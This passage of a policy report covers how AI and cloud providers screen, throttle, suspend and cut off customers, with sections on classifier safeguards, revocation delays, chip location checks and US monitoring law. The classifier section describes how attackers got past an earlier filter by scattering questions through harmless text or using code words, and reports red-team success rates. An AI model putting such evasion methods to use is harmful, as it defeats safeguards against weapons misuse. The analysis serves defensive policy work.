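| Suspend | The account loses access during an investigation | Everything the customer runs there may stop | A person, unless the account is on a list of barred customers or its key is stolen |
| Terminate | The provider ends the contract | The customer has to move elsewhere and may lose data | A person |

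A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model and the other data needed to resume training. Developers save checkpoints regularly in case a machine fails, so a pause doesn't have to destroy much work. But the customer's software normally creates them, so a provider that can't see inside the machine would have to give notice before stopping it. A violator could use that time to copy the checkpoint elsewhere.

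Throttling can give a provider more time to investigate. If a training run has 20 days left and the provider takes away half its chips, the run will need about 40 more days. An honest customer is delayed but can keep working.

Automatic action is best when harm can occur within seconds and the provider can easily reverse a mistake. Human review is better for slower harms and for blocks that could put a customer out of business. No public figures appear to exist on how long compute providers take to review suspected AI violations. If each of the 402 alerts in the first example took two hours to check, one person would need about 20 working weeks, and a team of 20 would need about a week. Cases that depend on foreign company records could take much longer. A provider should therefore review the largest clusters and the runs closest to completion first.

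Providers can also respond without telling the customer, which makes it harder for an evader to learn what triggered the detector. Anthropic initially did this with Fable 5's safeguards against its use in developing other frontier language models. It then apologised and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives, according to Fortune (2026). Hidden responses are unfair to honest customers, who can't contest a decision they don't know about.

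### Screening prompts and answers

Model providers have to decide automatically whether to block each request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The system's first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each token as the model generates it. The probe needs very little extra computation because it uses internal values the model has already calculated. For one open model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The system averages the scores over several tokens so that one unusual word doesn't cause an alarm.

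If the average is high enough, a second classifier, a small language model trained for the purpose, reads the prompt and the answer so far. The system combines this classifier's score with the probe's and stops the answer if the result is too high. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a question through harmless-looking text, or by telling the model to answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Checking the prompt and answer together makes these tricks easier to spot. The tricks can make the model much less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

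When Anthropic tested the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000. A version described in 2025 had refused 0.38% and increased computing by 23%. The new system needs 3.5% as much extra computing as its predecessor, so if the predecessor added 23%, the new one adds less than 1%. The paper's main text doesn't give the added delay in seconds, but the delay is probably small for most users because about 94% of traffic goes through only the probe.

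Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. In 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No method worked on all eight. Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. This suggests an improvement, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If the new system were no better than the old one and attempts were independent, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none.

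In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks. The test doesn't measure how much real misuse the system catches, because attackers who get past it don't report that they did.

Most refusals may be mistakes even if the system refuses only 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If ten of the million were dangerous and the system caught them all, only one refusal in 50 would be correct. A cloud company couldn't shut down clusters on such evidence. But refusing a question about nerve gas can be justified, because the harm from answering a dangerous one is easily 50 times the harm of annoying a user with a mistaken refusal.

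### Wider blocking on Fable 5

Anthropic blocks a much broader range of requests on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and these triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because a session can contain many queries. When a classifier triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. A false alarm was therefore less disruptive for the user than an outright refusal would have been.

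Anthropic deliberately blocked some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With this margin, a narrow jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests near the edge of the blocked area, while the dangerous ones remain blocked.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, as well as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They are meant to allow debugging and installing security updates. Anthropic acknowledges that penetration testing can be legitimate, depending on who does it and with what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request, so allowing this work safely requires identity checks.

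The blocking affected some users more than the 5% average suggests, and a biologist would have encountered the classifiers far more often than a lawyer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

Anthropic has since narrowed some of the blocking. In its tests, an August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the models it released around the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to the Amazon jailbreak flagged more harmless coding requests. Both figures reflect how often the classifiers intervene, which is easier to measure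 than how often they are wrong.

### Keeping conversations to find patterns

Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to catch misuse spread over many conversations or accounts. The policy covered business customers and people using the models through other companies' clouds. Anthropic said the data would also help it detect new jailbreaks and identify false positives. It promised to log any staff access to the data and not to train models on it.

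Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes steal a company's access credentials, and that this theft is hard to detect without looking for unusual behaviour over time. But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to let Anthropic keep their data. Anthropic's new system lets them store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated software checks the records and sends any alerts to the customer's staff, without Anthropic's employees needing to read them.

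This arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It is much less suitable when the customer is breaking the rules, because it would be reviewing the evidence against itself.

The 30-day rule still applied by default in November 2026, including to the newer Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications while they wait for the new system. The live classifiers still check their requests.

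OpenAI is testing a different approach, announced in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its software looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This protects customers' privacy but makes false alarms harder to recognise.

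### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. Google suspended many accounts in the same action and gave Railway no warning. The resulting outage affected Railway's 3 million users, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). The case shows how much disruption a mistaken suspension can cause, though it did not involve AI rules.

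Google restored access to Railway's account seven minutes after Railway filed an urgent request (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). But the outage lasted about eight hours, because the disks, machines and network connections had to recover separately. Even software on Railway's own hardware and on Amazon's cloud became unreachable, because Railway's system for directing traffic ran on Google Cloud. A provider that suspends an account shouldn't assume that restoring access will undo the damage.

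Khanduri and De Arkland mention no compensation. Railway says it spends about $2 million a month on Google Cloud, according to The Stack, so a refund for eight hours would be about $22,000. The cost to Railway's users was probably far higher, and a provider that counted only its own lost revenue would badly underestimate C. Google may also lose business, because Railway plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup.

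Railway's account manager at Google got involved directly, but individual users usually have to rely on a form. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and export their data, and says it will reply as soon as it can. Whether a provider must explain its decision depends on the law and the contract.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) is a rare source of large-scale data on appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed.

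The true number of wrongful bans is hard to infer from these figures. If 11% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The figure of 42,000 is probably too low, because some wrongly banned people will have given up or opened another account.

Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day, so if each took ten minutes to review, it would need about 46 people working eight hours every day. A compute provider would have far fewer appeals, but each could involve thousands of chips and require days of investigation. The provider could limit the damage by keeping a suspended customer's data and reserving its machines until the appeal is decided. But at $2 per chip-hour, holding 1,000 idle chips for a week would cost $336,000.

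## Cutting off access, from decision to stopped work

After deciding to block a customer, a provider has to update every server that might accept the customer's requests and stop any work already running. The large cloud providers document delays of under a minute to about a day for these updates to take effect. Such delays hardly matter for a training run that lasts weeks, but they are often too long to stop someone from copying data and always too long to stop a chatbot's harmful answer.

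### From a changed permission to a refused request

A revocation goes through five stages.

1. An administrator or a program changes the customer's permission in the control plane.
2. The control plane copies the change to the cloud's other regions, which are groups of data centres in different parts of the world.
3. Servers discard the old permission from their caches (temporary local copies), and access tokens issued under it expire.
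4. Open sessions close.
5. Running jobs stop.

AWS keeps the permissions for all its commercial regions in a single control plane in Virginia. Each region has a read-only copy and checks requests against it. Changes take time to travel between servers and regions, and caching can add to the delay, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*.

The delays below are documented in AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*; Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and its advice on compromised credentials; and Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* and its guide to continuous access evaluation.

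| Change or credential | Documented delay or lifetime |
|---|---|
| AWS permission change | A few minutes |
| AWS temporary credential | Lasts 15 minutes to 36 hours, 12 hours by default |
| Google Cloud permission change | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud group change | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Google Cloud token for a software account | Lasts up to 60 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer extends it |
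| Azure role change | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure group or role change for a software account | Several hours, with a cache of around 24 hours |
| Microsoft continuous access evaluation, urgent event | Near real time, at most about 15 minutes |
| Microsoft continuous access evaluation, policy or group change | Up to a day, or two hours in some cases |

Access can be cut off before a credential expires. AWS checks the permissions behind a temporary credential each time someone uses it, so removing those permissions makes the credential useless. An administrator can also revoke all of a role's current sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this blocks everyone who signed in before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. Anyone who signs in later gets access again, so the administrator also has to remove the permission to sign in.

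Google Cloud can't revoke the tokens it issues to software accounts, so an administrator has to disable the account or write a rule that denies it access. Removing someone from a group is a slow way to block them, because group changes take effect more slowly than direct permission changes, and removing a member generally takes longer than adding one.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation addresses the same problem. An ordinary Microsoft token is valid for an hour by default, and the service that receives it doesn't check whether anything has changed since Microsoft issued it. With continuous access evaluation, the token issuer notifies the service to stop accepting a user's tokens when, for example, an administrator disables the account or the user changes a password. The service keeps its own copy of the rules about network addresses, so it enforces those rules instantly.

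Microsoft first built this into its email, Teams and SharePoint services, and Wong (2025) announced its extension to Azure DevOps, a service for software developers. An AI provider could use the same design to control access to rented AI chips, but it would have to fill some gaps. For example, Microsoft's version doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to outside contractors.

Access can last longer than a company tells its users. In 2026, the security company Aikido created and deleted Google API keys in ten trials. Google told users on the deletion screen that deleted keys could no longer make requests, but the keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23, according to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. A newer type of key for the Gemini API stopped working after about a minute, and keys for software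 accounts after about five seconds. According to Aikido, Google at first declined to change anything but reopened the report in May as a top-priority bug.

The five-second result suggests that the longer delays come more from design choices than from physical limits. Most of these figures describe how quickly customers can cut off their own users and software. A provider that suspends a whole account has other controls and may be faster.

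### Why a worldwide cloud can't make every change instant

Suppose an administrator revokes a customer's access in Virginia just as the link to Frankfurt fails, and the customer then sends a request to Frankfurt. The Frankfurt servers can't check whether the customer's access has changed. They can accept the request because their copy of the access rules still permits it, or refuse it to be safe. If they refuse, they have to refuse every other customer too, because any of them might have lost access. When links fail, a distributed system can't both guarantee up-to-date answers everywhere and keep answering every request, a result computer scientists call the CAP theorem.

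AWS chose to keep access checks running in a region that has lost contact with the control plane. Long-term access keys work there indefinitely, and customers can get new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Administrators may be unable to change permissions while the region is cut off, and the region may have missed their latest changes. This is the right choice for most customers, who would otherwise lose their services whenever the connection failed. But it means that nobody can promise a regulator that a block will take effect within a fixed time.

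Using the latest permissions for every check slows a system down, even when all the links work. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, YouTube and Google Cloud. Its designers decided against always using the latest permissions because each check would need slow messages between distant data centres, and the system would fail more often. Instead, each region has its own copy of the permissions. A service that needs fresher information can send a timestamp with its request, and Zanzibar then uses permissions at least that recent.

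In one week of December 2018, Zanzibar handled up to 4.2 million permission checks a second. About 99% of them did not need permission data from the last ten seconds, so a local copy was usually good enough. Zanzibar answers more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

An AI provider could divide its checks by risk in a similar way. Requests to start 1,000 chips are rare, and a customer won't notice if the control plane takes a fifth of a second to confirm the permission. For chatbot requests, which are far more frequent, checking a copy of the permission that is a few seconds old would be enough.

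A provider can also set a maximum delay by accepting some loss of availability. For example, a region could refuse all new chip rentals if it had lost contact with the control plane for five minutes. A revoked customer could then rent more chips for at most five minutes, but a longer network failure would stop honest customers from renting new ones.

### Checking every request, expiring tokens and pushed revocations

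A provider can check each request centrally, issue tokens that expire quickly, or send revocations to its servers as they happen. To compare the load, suppose 10 million users are active at once and each sends a request every ten seconds. With tokens that last T seconds, the central system handles

renewals per second = active users ÷ T

The last row of the table assumes 1,000 revocations a day, each sent to 10,000 servers.

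| Method | Central load | Delay before a block takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Check every request centrally | 1,000,000 checks a second | Almost none, but every request waits for an answer |
| Five-minute tokens | About 33,000 renewals a second | Up to 5 minutes |
| One-hour tokens | About 2,800 renewals a second | Up to an hour |
| Pushed revocations | About 120 messages a second | Seconds to minutes, if the message arrives |

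When Microsoft tried short-lived tokens, they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. These tokens have to be renewed more often, and each time a renewal fails, a user who should still have access loses it.

Pushed revocations are fast, and they add little load because revocations are much rarer than requests. But a server that misses the message keeps accepting the token until it expires. Microsoft nevertheless extends token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours when it uses continuous access evaluation. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the normal lifetime as 60–90 minutes. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security.

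That trade-off makes sense for office email, where a service that loses contact for a few hours would otherwise lock everyone out. For a legally required block, it is safer to push revocations and also keep one-hour tokens. The push normally stops the customer within minutes, and the expiry limits the delay to an hour if the push fails.

### Stopping work that is already running

Revoking a permission stops new requests, but a training program that is already running may not need to make any. Google Cloud warns that software using a disabled account immediately loses access to the customer's resources. A training job that reads its data from cloud storage would therefore fail at the next read, but a job with all its data on the machine's own disks could keep running.

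The provider therefore has to stop the machines themselves. It can list them from the control plane's records, turn off any scaling software that would replace them, and shut them down in every region. On bare-metal machines, it can switch off the power remotely through the server's management controller, a small separate computer. It can also disconnect the network. A drop in power draw then confirms that the work has stopped.

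The chips in a large training run usually exchange results at every step, so conventional training software halts when one machine disappears. Developers plan for such failures by keeping spare machines and restarting from the last checkpoint, so the provider has to keep the customer from getting replacements. Stopping a few dozen machines could still interrupt a run on thousands of chips while the provider stops the rest.

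Open sessions can also outlast a revocation. In Microsoft's office software, someone who loses access while co-editing a document may be able to continue until they close it. A session with an AI agent could likewise continue for hours after access is revoked if the provider checked permission only at the start. The provider can avoid this by checking again before each step the agent takes.

In 2024, the California legislature tried to make this ability a legal duty. Its bill SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Operators would have needed this ability for any customer renting enough computing to train the largest models the bill covered. The bill set no time limit in minutes or hours for "promptly", and a shutdown that took a day could have been prompt enough for a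 three-month training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### The delay budget

The total delay, D, now has more parts than before, because blocking includes spreading the decision, waiting for tokens to expire and stopping the work:

D = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token life + stopping the work

Some of these can overlap or not apply. If a server checks permissions on every request, as AWS does, the time left on a token doesn't matter.

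The table applies this budget to three harms. The first is the 29-day training run from earlier, with billing data that arrive two days late and a two-week review. The second is copying a terabyte of data at 10 gigabits per second. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so this takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

| | Training run | Copying a terabyte | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the harm is complete | 29 days | 13 minutes | A few seconds |
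| Detection | 2 days | 5 minutes | Under a second |
| Decision | 14 days | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propagation | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| Remaining token life | Up to 12 hours | None to 1 hour | None |
| Stopping the work | 1 hour | Seconds | None |
| Total delay | About 16½ days | 7 minutes to over an hour | Under a second |
| In time? | Yes, with about 12 days left | Partly at best | Yes, if a filter recognises the answer |

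For the training run, everything after the decision takes about 13 hours, or 3% of the total. Faster revocation would therefore save little time, while a quicker review could save days. Very large clusters leave less time to decide. The 100,000 chips in an earlier example reach 10²⁵ operations in 69 hours, so the same detection and blocking delays would leave less than eight hours for the decision.

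Fast revocation matters much more for the terabyte. If the provider takes seven minutes to stop the copying, including two for the revocation to propagate, the other party already has about half the data. If propagation takes seven minutes instead, it has 90%, and if a server accepts an old token for an hour, the copying finishes long before the block takes effect. This timeline also leaves no time for a person to look at the alert.

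The provider can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave. At 10 megabytes a second, the limit in the earlier example of restricted chip networks, a terabyte takes about 28 hours to copy. That is long enough for an alert to reach an engineer, who can check with the customer before cutting the connection. Customers with a legitimate need to move large amounts of data would have to request an exception.

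Even AWS's 30 seconds is too long to stop a single harmful answer, so only a filter can block it. Revoking the account afterwards only prevents further answers.

### What a block can't undo

A block ends future access but can't retrieve anything the customer has already taken. A customer that has downloaded a model can run it on other machines indefinitely. The customer can also keep using data it has copied and answers it has saved for training another model.

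The value of a partial copy depends on what it contains. Half of a customer database is still a serious leak, but half of a model's weights are of little use on their own. A model with 500 billion weights takes up a terabyte at two bytes per weight, so the provider in the terabyte example might protect a model with the seven-minute block but not a dataset of the same size.

Checkpoints reduce the effect of blocking a training run. If a provider stops a 90-day run on day 60, a customer with a recent checkpoint needs only 30 more days on the same number of chips elsewhere. A customer that copies a checkpoint to outside storage every night loses at most a day's work. The provider can freeze the checkpoints in its own storage, but not copies stored elsewhere.

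The block's effect then depends on whether the customer can find other chips. A barred company that needs 10,000 chips may spend months looking for a new supplier, and each provider it approaches can also refuse. A block is much less effective if the remaining work fits on a few hundred chips that are easy to rent.

### Who else loses access

A block can also affect people who did nothing wrong. AWS warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone using that role, who may lose unsaved work. Google Cloud warns that revoking all of an organisation's sessions can end long-running processes. An administrator who doesn't yet know which account an intruder has used may have to accept this damage.

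Cutting off a customer does more damage when that customer has customers of its own. Google's mistaken suspension of Railway disrupted about 3 million users, and Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 interrupted a British government institute's safety tests. If a provider suspended a company that sold a transcription service to hospitals, doctors could lose the service mid-shift without knowing why.

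Providers could reduce this risk by recording in advance which accounts support emergency services, hospitals or power networks. For those accounts, they could stop new training jobs at once but either leave existing services running for a few hours or switch their users to a less capable model. A violator might falsely claim to run a critical service, so the provider would have to check the claim when the customer signs up.

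Restoring access cut off by mistake also takes time. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled user, the change typically takes effect in SharePoint and Teams after 15 minutes and in its email service after 35–40.

### Location checks and other controls in the chip

The methods described so far all depend on a provider that can cut off a customer's access. Controls built into a chip or attached to it could also apply to chips that buyers own, but of these controls, only location checks were close to wide use by late 2026.

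A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres of fibre away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so a late answer is a reason to check where the chip is, but not proof that it has been moved.

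Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is the secret key. If someone extracted it from the chip, another device could answer in the chip's place. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on remote checks. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras with existing technology, but the data centres would have to let them in.

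The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November, senators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

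The Chip Security Act might not require remote location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have let American companies certify that they kept secure control of their own chips abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the committee's later version treats periodic inspections as one option and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that operators could move chips before an inspection they expected. The objection is fair, but the department could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

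Accounts differ on whether remote checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

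Nvidia then announced, without waiting for Congress, that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This could expose smuggling, but it does little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely is still where its owner says it is.

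Expiring usage licences, still only a proposal for AI chips, would make a chip stop or slow down unless it regularly received a signed permission. As with access tokens, choosing how long they last would mean trading off fast cutoff against reliability. If licences lasted 30 days, a customer could keep computing for up to 30 days after a refusal. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. On 100,000 H100s, it is 10²⁶, enough for a complete frontier training run. Large clusters would therefore need much shorter licences than small ones.

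Cutting the power is possible today, even on bare-metal machines. But it affects other tenants, can destroy unsaved work, and can strain the local electricity grid if the cluster is large. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 H100s use 140 megawatts, so an operator would normally want to shut them down in stages.

### The risks of a remote off switch

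A switch that can disable chips anywhere in the world would be a valuable target for attackers. Anyone who stole the keys that sign its commands, or bribed an employee who held them, could shut down AI systems at hospitals and banks as well as those of prohibited users. Requiring signatures from several organisations would make theft harder, but it would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

Mistakes would spread as fast as valid commands. In June 2025, a faulty policy change at Google reached every region within seconds. Operators usually reduce this risk by introducing changes one region at a time. A provider could do this for rules that cover all customers and still send a block on one named customer everywhere at once, because an error in that block would affect only that customer.

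Expiring licences don't need anyone to send a shutdown command, but chips also stop if the licensing system fails for too long. If chips with 30-day licences renewed them after 15 days, the system could be down for 15 days before the first honest customer lost access. With one-hour licences renewed after 30 minutes, engineers would have half an hour to repair it.

Scher and Thiergart describe one tamper-protection design that encloses a chip and its secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. A faulty sensor could trigger this and permanently ruin expensive hardware, whereas a mistaken account suspension can be reversed.

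Foreign buyers would also have to trust the government that controlled the switch. A European hospital group might accept a location check but refuse chips that Washington could turn off during a trade dispute, and buy less capable ones from another country. A switch that could only slow a chip's connections to other chips would be less threatening, since the hospital could still run its existing models.

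## United States law on monitoring customers' computing and data

US law lets cloud companies monitor their own machines fairly freely. It is stricter about what they may tell the government, and the Constitution limits what the government can order them to look for. Usage figures such as chip-hours have the least protection, and customers' data has the most. No court appears to have ruled on a law requiring compute providers to monitor AI work, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from cases about telephone records, email and images of child sexual abuse.

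### What a provider may monitor for its own purposes

Three federal statutes restrict monitoring. The Stored Communications Act covers data in storage, the Wiretap Act covers the content of communications in transit, and the pen-register law covers information about where communications go.

Section 2701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), part of the Stored Communications Act, makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation. It exempts conduct that the service provider authorises, so Amazon wouldn't violate the section by letting an engineer open a customer's file on its servers. But Amazon would probably breach its contract, because, according to Lu, the company promises not to access customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it.

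The Wiretap Act bans intercepting the content of a communication as it travels. A model provider can usually read the prompts users send it because it is the intended recipient. A compute provider carrying a customer's traffic to someone else is not the recipient, but it may intercept the traffic when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property, which would cover stopping an attack on its network. It is less clear whether this exception covers searching traffic for signs of an export violation. Getting the customer's consent in the contract is safer, because federal law requires consent from only one party to a communication, though some states require it from all parties.

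The pen-register law bans recording the addressing and routing information of communications without a court order. Providers are allowed to record it without one to operate and test their services, to protect themselves and their users from abuse, or with the user's consent. A cloud company can therefore usually log which network addresses a customer's machines contact, and these contacts are one possible sign of compute structuring. Neither this law nor the Wiretap Act seems to restrict ordinary chip telemetry, such as power draw and memory use, because these measurements are not communications.

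### What a provider may tell the government

The Stored Communications Act is much stricter about disclosure. A company that offers storage or processing to the public generally may not knowingly give a customer's content to anyone, or give its records about the customer to the government, but it may give those records to private companies. The act would not stop Microsoft from telling Google how many chips a customer rents, but Microsoft would need an exception to volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department.

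Some proposals would add up each customer's use across providers. The act would allow a private clearinghouse to receive the records for this, but a government body would need customers' consent or some other legal basis. Courts might still treat a nominally private clearinghouse as governmental if its purpose were to inform the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit that receives reports of child-abuse images, as a government entity or agent.

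The act's exceptions suit emergencies better than compute thresholds. A provider may disclose content or records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. That would cover a chatbot user who seems about to release a pathogen, but not a company three weeks from completing a forbidden training run. A provider may also give police content it obtained "inadvertently" that appears to concern a crime, but content found by a filter that deliberately scans customers' files would be hard to describe that way.

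A provider may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. A cloud company could use this exception to report someone who broke into its systems. It might argue that reporting an export violation protects it from penalties, but this stretches the exception's wording. The proposed Cloud Security Act would help by letting providers report voluntarily to Commerce without relying on an older exception.

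The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out how the government can compel disclosure. The last two rows of the table come from the pen-register law and the Wiretap Act.

| Information | What the government normally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, session times and types of service used | A subpoena |
| More detailed records, such as usage logs and telemetry | A court order or a warrant |
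| Communications that an email or messaging service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Content that a cloud company stores or processes for a customer | A warrant or, after notifying the customer, a subpoena or court order |
| Network addresses, recorded as the customer uses them | A pen-register order |
| Content, intercepted in transit | A wiretap order |

To get a court order for detailed records, the government must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. It can meet this test for one suspicious customer, but not for a monthly report on everyone who rents 1,000 chips. The government can get session times by subpoena without meeting this test, but the statute's list of records available by subpoena doesn't mention the number of chips.

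The act lets the government require customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods. An agency that created a routine reporting duty by regulation would therefore be open to legal challenge. Commerce's 2024 proposal on foreign customers' training runs would have raised this problem, but it never took effect. Congress could solve the problem by expressly authorising the reports by statute. Providers could also make customers consent to reporting when they sign up, and BIS could require such consent as a condition of a chip licence.

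The Stored Communications Act has gaps because Congress designed it in 1986 for services such as email and remote data processing. It covers disclosure only by services offered to the public, so it may not protect the records of a company's in-house AI laboratory. It protects content sent for processing only if the provider doesn't have permission to access that content for other services, so a model provider whose terms let it train on customers' prompts might fall outside that protection. Congress last changed the rules on voluntary disclosure in 2018, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*.

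Investigators can, by request and without a court order, require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and the government can extend this by another 90. This would help if a customer seemed likely to delete its logs. But the request doesn't give investigators access to the records or require the provider to collect anything new.

### When a provider searches on the government's behalf

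The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. If the government gets a company to search on its behalf, the company may become a government agent, and the amendment then applies.

Federal appeals courts disagree on when a company that conducts a search is a government agent. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search and whether the company meant to help the government. The First Circuit also considers how much control the government had. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company is a government agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely enough.

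Most of the relevant cases concern scanning for child-abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned a user's files, because no law compelled the scan. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning.

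Lu applies these cases to AI computing. A rule like Commerce's 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report certain training runs they knew about, would probably not make them government agents. An order to search customers' training data probably would, because Lu found no public sign that the major cloud companies already examine the details of customers' models. A company could point to its acceptable-use policy, which bans illegal and harmful activity, as a business reason for searching, but that reason would be less convincing if the company started searching only after the government ordered it to.

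Under these cases, a law that covers only what providers already know gives them a reason to learn little, while a law that makes them investigate is more likely to bring in the Fourth Amendment. Telemetry may partly avoid this problem, because many providers already collect it to tune their services and could plausibly start classifying workloads to improve efficiency or prevent fraud. Courts have said little about companies with mixed motives, and an employee's email saying that a classifier exists "for Commerce" could damage the company's case.

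Even a search by a government agent can be lawful without a warrant. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered drug and alcohol tests that railways carried out under federal rules, but it upheld the tests because of the government's special need to keep railways safe. The government could make a similar argument for monitoring the largest AI clusters, particularly if the monitoring revealed little about customers and was mainly meant to prevent accidents rather than gather evidence for prosecutions.

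### Alerts that no employee has checked

If a private company has already searched a file, the government may generally repeat the search without a warrant, as long as it doesn't learn significantly more than the company did. This private-search doctrine is hard to apply when software flags a file and no employee opens it.

Software that scans for known child-abuse images calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each file and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as illegal. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit allowed the police to open the matching files without a warrant, based on a finding that Google's system was reliable enough that opening them revealed nothing new. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), reasoning that the government merely confirmed the match when it looked at a file.

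The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), holding that a government agent went beyond Google's search by opening flagged files that nobody at the company had viewed. In *Ackerman*, the Tenth Circuit likewise found that the government exceeded AOL's search by opening an email that AOL's software had flagged but no employee had examined.

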